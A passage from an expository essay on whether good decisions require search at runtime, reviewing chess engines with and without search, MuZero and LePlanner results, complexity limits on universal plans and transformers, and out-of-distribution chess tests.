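Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further causes. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to go wrong. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. Chess masters recruited to study its games found that it played aggressively and often gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. This worked very well against people, but most of its losses to programs could be explained by a single tactical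 blunder that the opponent refuted. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and then lost a piece to a simple pawn advance.

This is the kind of mistake to expect from a player that doesn't look ahead. The capture probably resembled many captures that work, and only checking the opponent's replies would have shown that this one didn't.

#### Naming a move outright

To compare the three prediction targets, the researchers trained smaller networks of 9 million parameters each on 40 million examples per target. The action-value and state-value players were about equally strong. Both were rated roughly 250 points above the behavioural-cloning player, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81 per cent against it.

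The 250-point gap could come from comparing the legal moves, but it could also come from the training targets. Behavioural cloning learned only which move Stockfish ranked best, so a move that was nearly as good counted as no better than a blunder. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, provides some support for this. Its policy network learns from visit counts, which carry more information than the best move alone. Choosing moves in a single pass, the network had a tournament rating of 2292, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's largest network, which scored every legal move.

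#### The effect of depth

A transformer's layers run in sequence, so a deeper network can carry out a longer chain of steps. The researchers wondered whether networks might use this to run something like a search internally, so they varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with 2 layers, 40.5 with 4, 79.5 with 8, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32.

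Depth evidently helps up to a point. It's hard to say more, because the 32-layer network also had the narrowest layers, and nobody explained why four layers did worse than two. The results would fit either a learned search or recognition of complicated patterns, since both could need several layers. Telling which it is requires looking inside a network, as other researchers have done with Leela.

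#### Repetition and drifting

Two of the failures had little to do with tactics. In chess, a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network received only the current position, so it couldn't detect an approaching repetition. The researchers added a rule that treats any move producing a position for the third time as a draw, but the player still couldn't avoid positions where its opponent could force such a draw.

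This is mainly a problem with the input. Search alone wouldn't solve it, because even a program that searched a thousand moves ahead would miscount repetitions if it had no record of the game so far.

The other failure was that the player, when it was winning easily, sometimes drifted from one winning line to another without finishing the game. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves, but the researchers had converted all these reports to a 100 per cent chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore had the same label. In one game, the smallest network's player passed over a knight move that would have forced mate in three and made another that forced it in five. Because the player had no memory of the line it had started, it might begin a different one on the next turn. Each detour gave it another chance to blunder, and a won game could end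 in a draw or a loss.

Every move in such a sequence can be "good" by the standard the network learned, but the network lacks a way to favor moves that make progress. A search deep enough to reach checkmate would provide one, and the researchers did use search to fix the problem. When the network gave all of its top five moves more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, the program checked this with the search-based engine Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The network's rating of 2895 therefore reflects a little help from search in finishing won games.

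### What a search adds to the same network

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among the players, with 400 games for each pair.

| Player | Look-ahead at runtime | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network, 270 million parameters | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move | 1992 | 82.0% |
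| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, ordinary use | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* warns against comparing the engines directly, because they differ in much more than search. AlphaZero and Leela receive the history of the game, which DeepMind's network does not. They also learned from self-play, AlphaZero from 44 million games, whereas DeepMind's network learned from Stockfish's labels on 10 million games. Even the two versions of Stockfish are 224 points apart with about the same thinking time, because the version that produced the labels had to spend 50 milliseconds on every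 legal move, including hopeless ones. The network's 412-point deficit to that version is therefore a rough measure of how much of Stockfish it failed to reproduce, and isn't entirely due to the lack of search.

Comparing two versions of the same engine avoids most of these problems. Leela's policy network has a rating of 2292 alone and 2858 with 400 simulations per move, a difference of 566 points. The full program's expected score against its own policy network is

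$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-566/400}} \approx 0.96,$$

or 96 points from 100 games. For AlphaZero the gap is 693 points and the expected score 98 per cent. Looking one move ahead with the value network recovers part of this, but full search still adds 440 points for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero.

These gaps are large for a small amount of search, but the same table shows that a better network can make up much of the difference. Leela's value network, looking one move ahead, would score about 43 per cent against AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

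### Leela's newer networks

AlphaZero and early versions of Leela used convolutional networks, which repeatedly combine each square's information with that of its neighbors. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), these networks often missed ideas involving squares far apart on the board. Transformers can combine each square's information directly with that of every other square.

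Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a transformer with about 240 million parameters on Leela's self-play games. When it chose each move in a single pass, it was rated 2347, slightly higher than DeepMind's network, and used about a thirtieth as much arithmetic per move. With the one-move look-ahead, its rating was 2385.

Monroe and Chalmers give an example of a network judging a position better than a very large search did. In a game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break down. When they gave a position from the game to their largest network, it put 92.8 per cent of its probability on the only move that draws and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own side as winning easily. For more than 100 moves,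 its evaluation stayed above a level that normally means a 99 per cent chance of winning, but the game was drawn.

This position was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur, but it does show a limit of search. If a program misjudges a fortress, it will also misjudge most of the positions that follow from it, and examining billions of them may only repeat the error.

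Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) trained a newer and stronger version of the design, with 191 million parameters, on games that Leela had played against itself with a search of 600 positions per move. In a tournament that fixed the rating of DeepMind's network at 2299, it was rated 2374 in a single pass and 2466 with one-move look-ahead, each with a margin of error of about 37 points either way. The second rating is almost identical to AlphaZero's 2470 with search, but the two come from different tournaments, so the match is only suggestive. Ratings for the same player can vary a good deal. Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's policy network at 1620, a figure taken from the DeepMind study, but a later version of that study gives 1777.

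Monroe and colleagues also tested their network inside the full engine. Without search, it was 278 points stronger than an older convolutional network of about the same size when both chose moves in one pass, and 298 points stronger when both looked one move ahead. With search, it made Leela only 105 to 112 points stronger, depending on the time allowed. The conditions differed, but search had probably already been correcting many of the older network's mistakes. We should be careful about concluding that networks will make search unnecessary, because a better network also improves the program that searches, and the gap between playing with and without search can shrink without closing.

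Their paper also considers a descriptive question, which is what move a human player will make. Allie, a 2025 model that predicts this, was right 55.7 per cent of the time using its network alone and 55.9 per cent with search. The new design reached 57.1 per cent without search. Search adds almost nothing to these predictions, though it adds hundreds of rating points when the question is which move to play. This is roughly what one would expect, since people make plenty of moves that a search would reject.

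### Search during training and search during play

Two-player board games may be unusually favorable to search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, on a wider range of tasks. MuZero learns a model of what actions lead to, then runs MCTS inside that model instead of using the game's rules.

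The researchers tested MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari video games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. MuZero can use search to produce the targets its policy network learns from, to choose actions while gathering experience, and to choose actions in the final test. The researchers switched these uses on and off separately. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 per cent and the full system gets 100.

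| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Producing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these, but not in the test | 90.3% |
| Both of these and in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. For policies trained with search, removing it at test time lowered the score by a median of about a tenth. Search at test time helped strongly only in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, where the controller has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Sokoban didn't benefit strongly, although people generally regard it as a planning puzzle.

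Searching only two steps ahead during training was also enough for reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban. Hamrick and colleagues infer that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning. If so, the 90.3 per cent reflects how undemanding the tasks are as much as how well amortization works. The full system also used only 10 to 150 simulations per decision, so its 100 per cent is not an upper limit on what search could achieve.

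More search sometimes made the trained agents worse. With 625 simulations per decision, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than at the usual setting, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. Replacing that model with a perfect simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points.

Breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy network's priors, performed very badly, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five possible actions and choosing the result with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy network. The researchers' explanation is that the value network had mostly learned about positions that the policy tends to reach, so its estimates were unreliable for unlikely actions, and the search picked actions whose estimates were too high.

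Karnofsky's loop would have the same weakness, because any error in the predictor or the scoring rule could make a bad action score highest. A policy that rules out most actions in advance saves time and also limits the search to cases where the estimates can be trusted.

### An amortized controller against a matched search

All of these comparisons remove search from a system built around it. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, September 2026) instead compares a trained controller with a separate search method, with both using the same model to predict what actions will do. The comparison used four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, moving an arm to a target pose, steering through a doorway, and moving a cube with a robot arm.

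The search baseline was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples 300 candidate plans, predicts where each would lead, and uses the best ones to decide where to sample next. With five-step plans and 30 rounds of sampling, it predicts 45,000 steps to make one plan. LePlanner uses a form of iterative amortization. It produces a single plan, predicts its result, and revises it three times, which takes 20 predicted steps.

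The results depend on how often each method replans. On the block-pushing task, LePlanner succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts and CEM in 34 per cent when both replanned after every step. When both carried out all five steps before replanning, LePlanner succeeded in 88 per cent and CEM in 90. Each test had 50 attempts, and Bansal and colleagues don't count differences below about eight points as results. So the two methods are tied on this task when each uses its better setting. The paper's headline success rate of 98 per cent is the best of eleven sets of attempts, which averaged 94.5.

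The evidence is stronger for the cube. When both methods executed whole plans, LePlanner beat CEM by 12 to 24 points in each of six sets of attempts. It was also 3 to 49 times faster across the four tasks.

An earlier version of the controller had a problem much like the drifting chess player's. Both made each decision afresh by a standard that did not reward finishing. The controller's training objective scored only how close the plan came to the goal at the end of five steps. Replanning after every step reset that deadline, so the controller kept approaching the goal without arriving, and it succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts. Training it to reach the goal as early as the example data showed was possible fixed this without additional search.

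LePlanner is evidence that a controller can work without a large search over candidates, but it still predicts the result of every plan it writes, so it doesn't show that a controller can work without predicting consequences. It trained with three revisions, and in a test that allowed many more, the predicted result improved through the fifth revision and got worse from the sixth. A search can usually make better use of extra time if its model is accurate.

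### Rare mistakes in long games

A policy without search can choose good moves nearly all the time and still lose almost every game to the same policy with search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game lasts 40 moves and that one blunder loses it. A player that avoids blunders on 98 per cent of its moves gets through only 45 per cent of games without one. If search raises the 98 per cent to 99.8, a change affecting fewer than one move in fifty, the player gets through 92 per cent of games without a blunder. This is consistent with the masters' finding that a single blunder explained most of the DeepMind network's losses to programs. Search matters less in video games, perhaps because a player can often recover from a poor action.

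Premise 3 therefore fails in chess if a good answer only has to be good enough to beat most people. Leela's policy networks give such answers in one pass, for positions that were not in their training data. The premise is more plausible if a good answer has to be about as good as anyone can find. In both chess engines, the network was already strong without search, but with 400 simulations it would win nearly every game against the same network without search. The difference was even larger in Go.

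The original argument was about reliable advice, and the more advice someone follows, the more reliable it must be. An oracle that is right 98 per cent of the time is excellent for a single question. But if the shop owner asks it a question every week for a year, and any bad answer would ruin the shop, she has about a 35 per cent chance of still being in business at the end.

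## Limits that computational complexity sets on policies

The chess networks lose to the same networks with search, perhaps only because they are too small or undertrained. If so, a good enough network could answer any planning question in one pass, and premise 3 would be false as a claim about runtime. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s, when some proposed doing all of a robot's planning before switching it on.

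### The debate over universal plans

A classical planner takes a situation and a goal and produces a list of actions. If something unexpected happens while the robot is carrying them out, the remaining actions may be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed replacing the list with a *universal plan*, which contains a reaction to every situation the robot could meet. The robot repeatedly reads its sensors and carries out the matching reaction. A universal plan closely resembles an amortized policy trained on solved cases, because a planner works out the reactions in advance.

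Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), was willing to ignore the cost of working all this out, but objected to the size of the result. A robot with $n$ yes-or-no sensors can face up to $2^n$ situations. Suppose its universal plan is a circuit of $g$ logic gates, with two inputs per gate and $a$ outputs that switch actions on or off. There are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ possible universal plans, because the designer can pick any of $2^a$ combinations of outputs for each situation. But there are at most

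$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

circuits, because there are 16 types of gate and each of the $2g+a$ connections can start at any gate or sensor. Most universal plans therefore have no circuit until $g$ is enormous. With a single output, the two numbers become equal at about 20 million gates for 30 sensors, and at about $7\times10^{27}$ gates for 100. In Ginsberg's view, an effective approach "must always be to look, to think, and only then to leap".

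The count covers all universal plans, and nearly all of them have no pattern. For example, a plan for a shop might recommend raising prices if the owner has 212 regular customers, lowering prices if she has 213, and closing down if she has 214, but nobody needs a circuit that computes such a plan. Ginsberg thought that useful plans are often irregular too, since moving one chess piece by a square can make a completely different move best. He may be right about chess, but this is a judgement about particular problems, and the count doesn't support it.

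He also noticed that his count might seem to rule out planning too, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. He replied that, intuitively, people can solve planning problems by figuring out what to do. A better answer is that size alone can't be the obstacle. A short planning program describes a complete universal plan, since it assigns an action to every situation, but it may take extremely long to produce each action.

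Ginsberg's test case was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than $9! = 362{,}880$ situations, and he thought a universal plan for them was impractical with ordinary sensors. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied with Blockhead, a program that solves the problem efficiently. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later calculated that the size of universal plans for $N$ blocks grows only as $N^3$, while the number of situations is about $N^N$. For nine blocks, $N^3$ is 729 and $N^N$ is 387 million. The plans stay small because their rules use variables, so one rule about "whichever block is on top of the one I need" covers a vast number of arrangements.

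Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, had already solved the fruitcake problem by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg reasonably objected that a sensor that reports "take action 1 now" leaves nothing for the universal plan to compute. Neural networks raise the same difficulty, because their early layers compute features for the later ones and could in principle do a good deal of planning.

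By the end of 1989 the two sides agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as a way of using storage to save time, and called both extremes of this trade-off undesirable. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had never argued that it was impractical to prepare for all the reasonably likely situations. An adviser prepared for those situations could be very useful to the shop owner, though she might need advice most when something unlikely happens.

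### Chess endings as a complete table

Chess players already use universal plans, called *endgame tablebases*, for positions with only a few pieces left. A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from every checkmate. It marks the positions from which a player can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on until it has labelled every position a win, a loss or a draw. The Syzygy tablebases, a format designed by the programmer Ronald de Man, record each position's result and a measure of the distance to the next capture or pawn move.

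| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 26 billion | 0.9 gigabytes |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18 terabytes |

Each extra piece multiplies the storage a chess endgame table needs by more than a hundred. The seven-piece tables use about a third of a bit per position, which is possible only because neighboring positions often have the same result. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson point out in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that anything with a compact representation must have structure. Even at this rate of compression, a table for all of chess would take more than $10^{32}$ times the storage of the seven-piece set.

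The table allows perfect play in every position it covers. A program uses it by looking one move ahead, although a larger table could store the moves themselves. The stored distances keep the player from drifting between winning lines, as DeepMind's network did. One seven-piece win takes 549 moves against the best defence, and a table that stores distances to mate can guide a player through all of them.

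### Small, fast and complete policies

A tablebase is fast but huge, while a planning program is small but may be slow. Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, proved that small universal plans that always follow a shortest route to the goal almost certainly don't exist for planning problems in general. Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) also studied plan size in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) gave the fullest version of the result in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, which covers policies that reach the goal by any route, not only a shortest one.

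Jonsson and colleagues call a policy complete if following it eventually leads to the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They count it as small and fast if its size, its working memory and the time it takes to choose each action grow only polynomially with the length $n$ of the problem's description. This allows growth like $n^2$ or $n^3$ but excludes $2^n$. They proved that no policy can be small, fast and complete for every planning problem, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

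Dropping the limit on either the policy's size or its running time makes the problem trivial. If the policy can be any size, it can be a table arranged for fast lookup. If it can take any amount of time, it can be a planner that finds a shortest plan, performs the first action, discards the rest and starts again. The plans must be shortest ones because a planner with no memory could otherwise loop forever. In one example from the paper, it would keep switching the same fact on and off, each time as the first step of a valid plan.

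The proof uses a puzzle called 3SAT. Suppose the shop owner has $n$ yes-or-no decisions to make and a list of requirements, each offering up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "close on Mondays, or drop the toys, or keep the second till". She wants to know whether any set of decisions satisfies the whole list. For every $n$, Jonsson and colleagues built one planning problem that covers all such lists:

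1. There is a box to tick for each of the $8n^3$ possible requirements. At the start, the boxes for requirements that aren't on her list are already ticked.
2. One kind of action settles a decision for good. Another ticks the box of a requirement that a settled decision satisfies.
3. The goal is to have every box ticked, which is possible only if some set of decisions satisfies her whole list.

No plan for a 3SAT puzzle with $n$ decisions needs more than $8n^3+2n$ actions, which is 216,060 when $n=30$. If a small, fast and complete policy existed, an agent could follow it for that many steps and see whether it led to the goal. This would solve every such puzzle in polynomial time, using a polynomial amount of information prepared in advance for each $n$.

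The theorem applies however the prepared information was obtained, even if no computer could have produced it. Complexity theorists call this information "advice", and a trained network's parameters are an example. A longer training run therefore can't get around the result unless the network also becomes impractically large or slow.

The unproved belief concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, an infinite series of classes of problems, called levels. Each level contains the one before it and seems to be strictly larger. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if polynomial advice were enough to solve 3SAT quickly, every level above the second would equal the second. Most complexity theorists doubt that this happens, but their assumption is stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ, where P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time and NP those whose solutions can be checked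 in polynomial time.

A policy is "fast" here if it chooses each action quickly, even if it needs very many actions to reach the goal. For problems in which every action can be undone, Jonsson and colleagues propose a small policy that chooses actions at random, which takes little time per step. But even if only ten yes-or-no facts describe the problem, giving 1,024 possible situations, the policy may need 5.4 billion steps to establish with 90 per cent confidence that the goal is unreachable.

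### Easy and hard planning problems

The theorem concerns a method that has to work on every problem, but some kinds of problem are far easier than others. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) classifies many of these kinds by difficulty. STRIPS is a simple language in which a situation is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which change some of the facts.

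In general, deciding whether any plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. If planning could be solved in polynomial time, so could every problem in PSPACE, including everything in NP. Bylander proved that the problem stays this hard even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

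Planning becomes easier if actions can only make facts true and never undo them. No plan then has to be longer than the list of facts, and the problem drops to NP-complete. If each action changes a single fact and none of its preconditions requires a fact to be false, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A slightly modified blocks world meets these last conditions. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks, which takes at most 16 moves for nine blocks. However, finding the shortest plan for the blocks is NP-hard, so the difficulty can depend on whether the asker wants a good plan or the best one.

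Bylander emphasized that his results don't depend on the type of planner, and that they cover "deliberative" and "reactive" planners alike. This matters for premise 3 because his results also apply to systems that search. If a class of problems is intractable, a planner that has one minute will fail on some cases just as a policy does, although search has the advantage that it can continue for longer, such as a week.

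### What one pass through a transformer can compute

The theorem about universal plans allows any polynomial-time computation. One pass through a transformer is more limited because the number of layers is fixed, so a longer question increases the computation done in parallel but not the number of sequential steps.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if a transformer's arithmetic precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class consists of the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on.

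Suppose someone shuffles five different cups by swapping two at a time, and the network must report their final order from a written list of the swaps. A person would follow the swaps one by one. If TC⁰ circuits could do this for lists of every length, TC⁰ would equal a class that most theorists believe is larger. A network with more layers can handle longer lists, but a network with any fixed number of layers would probably fail beyond some length. The cups question is descriptive, so this limit applies to step-by-step computation in general, not only to planning.

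For planning, part of the result needs no unproved assumption. A computer can evaluate these transformers with memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input, and PSPACE-complete problems provably need more than that. So no single transformer of this kind can correctly decide every case of Bylander's planning problem in one pass.

Chain of thought loosens the limit, because the text stores intermediate results for later passes to use. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates in about $T$ steps of text. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that a transformer gains little from a logarithmic number of steps, but that a slightly generalized transformer with a polynomial number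 can solve exactly the problems in P. NP-hard problems therefore remain out of reach unless P equals NP.

Both papers prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, so the benefit of reasoning in real models has to be measured. The cups example also shows that a problem can require more steps without requiring search. A model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, without proposing alternatives or comparing their results.

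### Learned policies that mark where to search

Recent work on learned policies gives some idea of how often the hard cases arise in practice. For *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (October 2026), Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues had the language model GPT-6 Astra write policies for standard planning benchmarks. Each policy covers a whole domain, such as the blocks world with any number of blocks. One agent proposed the rules and another looked for tasks where they failed, while conventional software checked that the policy always terminated and solved the training tasks.

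The rules can store an object in a named slot, such as the next car for a ferry to carry. An ordinary rule has to work with any matching object it picks, so the program never needs to backtrack over that pick. A *choose rule* needs only one of its candidates to work. The program searches only at choose rules, where it tries the candidates in turn and backtracks when one fails.

Of the 43 policies, the 32 without choose rules solved 1,486 of their 1,500 test tasks. Levitron, the strongest of the three conventional planners compared, solved 1,117 with up to 30 minutes per task. Outside two domains, no training task had more than 65 objects, while test tasks had up to 19,615, so these policies were clearly not repeating stored plans.

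The other 11 policies solved 223 of 390 tasks, while Levitron solved 281. Their domains tend to have moves that look fine but make the task unsolvable. In peg solitaire, a legal jump can leave pegs that can't be removed, and in Sokoban, the player can push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out. On one set of 30 Sokoban tasks, the learned policy, which searched only at its marked points, solved 3, while Levitron's general-purpose search solved 27.

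Drexler and colleagues also proved where such choices are unavoidable. A policy of this type with no choose rules can decide in polynomial time whether a task has a solution, so it can't cover an NP-hard domain unless P equals NP. With choose rules, the program may have to try up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} B^i$$

sequences of choices, where $k$ is the largest number of real choices in one attempt and $B$ is the largest number of candidates for any of them. Seven choices among seven candidates give about 960,000 sequences. Actual searches can be far smaller. The policy for Snake solved 23 of its 30 tasks, although one attempt involved as many as 11,530 choices, and even two candidates for each would allow more sequences than any computer could try.

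The learned policies mostly matched the theory, with choose rules in NP-complete domains such as the card game Freecell and none in polynomial-time domains such as the blocks world. But a choose rule doesn't prove that a domain is hard. When the researchers removed features that can relate more than two objects at once, the model added choose rules in four domains that are solvable in polynomial time, using search to compensate for the missing features. This supports both sides of the fruitcake dispute, since the right concepts can remove the need to search, but someone has to find them first.

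The test for termination also limits these policies to plans of polynomial length. This excludes the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes $2^d-1$ moves with $d$ disks. Other policies can handle it, because a simple rule gives the next move from any position. An adviser that has to write out the whole plan has a harder job than one the user can consult again after each step.

### The version of premise 3 that the theory supports

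The theory supports a narrow form of premise 3, that for some families of problems, no policy of moderate size can reach the goal in every solvable case while taking only moderate time over each action. An adviser that must be right in all of those cases needs either an enormous store of answers or a runtime that can grow very large. The theory does not support the broader claim that every prescriptive question requires search, and the 32 policies without choose rules are counterexamples to it at runtime.

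Even then, these theorems don't show that the extra computation has to be a search, although the exact methods found so far for puzzles like 3SAT mostly try possibilities and backtrack.

The theorems are also about the worst case. A policy that fails on only one question in a billion counts as incomplete. Engineers routinely solve very large 3SAT problems because those that arise in practice have structure. The results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't determine what a particular network can do on an eight-by-eight board, where a complete table exists in principle. They also don't explain why search adds 566 rating points to Leela.

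A policy may serve the shop owner well if her decisions resemble the blocks world, where she can easily reverse a bad choice. A ten-year lease is hard to undo, like a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban, so it may be worth checking the consequences before she signs. But being able to undo every action doesn't guarantee that planning is easy, since Jonsson and colleagues proved that it can still be PSPACE-complete.

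Nilsson had suggested a compromise in the 1980s by making "plan" one of the actions in the table. The robot would react immediately in most situations and start a planner in the rest. Ginsberg accepted that this would work, but pointed out that someone has to mark the situations in which the stored reaction is wrong. A trained network has no such marks, so an adviser built on one would need another way to detect questions the network can't answer correctly.

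## Questions unlike the training data

The original argument is about reliable answers, and a network is probably least reliable on questions unlike the ones it trained on. If amortized policies give good advice only on familiar questions, premise 3, that finding a rare good plan requires generating and evaluating candidates, might still hold for unfamiliar ones.

### Millidge's claim

In the Conjecture essay, Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it did before. A chess program that uses MCTS, for example, can play arbitrarily well given only the rules and a very large amount of computation. An amortized player would have to see millions of games, and its play in unfamiliar positions would depend entirely on how well its network generalizes. Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly can't generalize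 accurately to cases arbitrarily far from their training data.

Millidge's example is a proposal to ask a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI with human values. He says this can't work even in theory. The model learns how probable different texts are from what people have written so far, which includes no real textbook from 2100. It does include present-day speculation about what such a book might say, so a better model would imitate that speculation more accurately. The model could produce the real solution only by generalizing "wrongly", which Millidge expects to become less likely as models improve.

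This is a good argument about a model that only imitates a fixed collection of text. But the collection doesn't determine how to continue a prompt unlike anything in it, so the answer depends on how the network generalizes, and it might generalize well. Trainers can also change the data. A commenter on the essay pointed out that in reinforcement learning, extra computing power mostly goes toward generating more experience, which can include the solutions a search would find. The limit Millidge describes therefore depends on what the training covered and how far networks generalize beyond it, and both can be tested.

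### Three kinds of novelty

A question can be new in different ways. The retired retailer may never have seen this toy shop, but he has seen many shops with falling sales. He may know how to handle a bad lease or an unreliable supplier, but not what to do when the landlord is also the supplier. Or the shop may have a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark based on a similar distinction taken from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. They trained Qwen language models on one set of problems and tested them on another.

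| Kind of novelty | Training problems | Test problem | Improvement on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case of a familiar type | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided figure | Notable |
| New combination of familiar parts | Find common divisors of whole numbers; find the roots of polynomials | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Limited |
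| Unfamiliar method | Count five-letter words from a few given letters, case by case | Count $n$-letter words from $n-1$ copies each of three letters | Little or none |

Working through cases is impractical for the last problem. It's much easier to count every $n$-letter word on three letters and subtract the three that would need $n$ copies of one letter, which gives $3^n - 3$. Mathematicians know this trick, so the test is easier than a problem with no known method. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so the results measure how far narrow training transfers and don't isolate what a network can do in one pass.

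### Chess from unfamiliar positions

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár tested single-pass play more directly. They removed about 2.5 million positions from ChessBench with features that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens, then trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's top-rated moves in the remaining positions. The network could output any move, including illegal ones.

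On puzzles with features missing from its training data, the model's first move was legal 99.6 per cent of the time. It found the whole solution to 54.7 per cent of these puzzles, only slightly less than the 58.8 per cent it managed on ordinary ones.

Whole games from unfamiliar starts were harder. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened levels of Stockfish. It came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, and its rating fell by 224 to 253 points relative to each Stockfish level. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network's difficulty lasted beyond the opening.

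On Lichess, where the players include both people and programs, the network was better than 48.5 per cent of players at ordinary chess and did almost as well at Chess960, where it was better than 42.9 per cent. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on remembered openings and patterns, while Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position. If so, shuffling the pieces handicaps human players as well as the network, which is roughly what we would expect from Millidge's claim.

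Ruoss and colleagues saw a bigger drop with their 9-million-parameter network. Its blitz rating against programs was 2054 at ordinary chess and 1539 at Fischer random chess, although ratings for different games aren't strictly comparable.

The network's knowledge of the rules generalized better than its strategy. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 per cent of its moves were legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. It also played in a tournament of Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last of six, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black without any training for the new goal. Ordinary Stockfish could not play Horde because it searches for checkmate, and White has no king. Search can adapt to a new goal only if someone supplies it, so the tournament had to use a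 version of Stockfish with Horde's rules built in.

### Imitators that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that an imitator can outperform the best player it copies. They trained transformers to predict the next move in human games on Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

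The explanation is a kind of voting. If $k$ players contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator learns their average,

$$\bar f(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a \mid s),$$

where $f_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that player $i$ chooses move $a$ in position $s$. If the imitator picks moves at random with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. But it can beat them all if it always picks the most probable move.

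Suppose, with invented numbers, that every player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise plays one of 15 worse moves, each with a probability of 4 per cent. Picking a move at random according to these probabilities finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, while picking the most probable move finds it every time. Picking the most probable move can also do better when each player is expert in different positions and guesses in the rest, because the guesses are spread over many moves and the expert's choice is left as the most probable.

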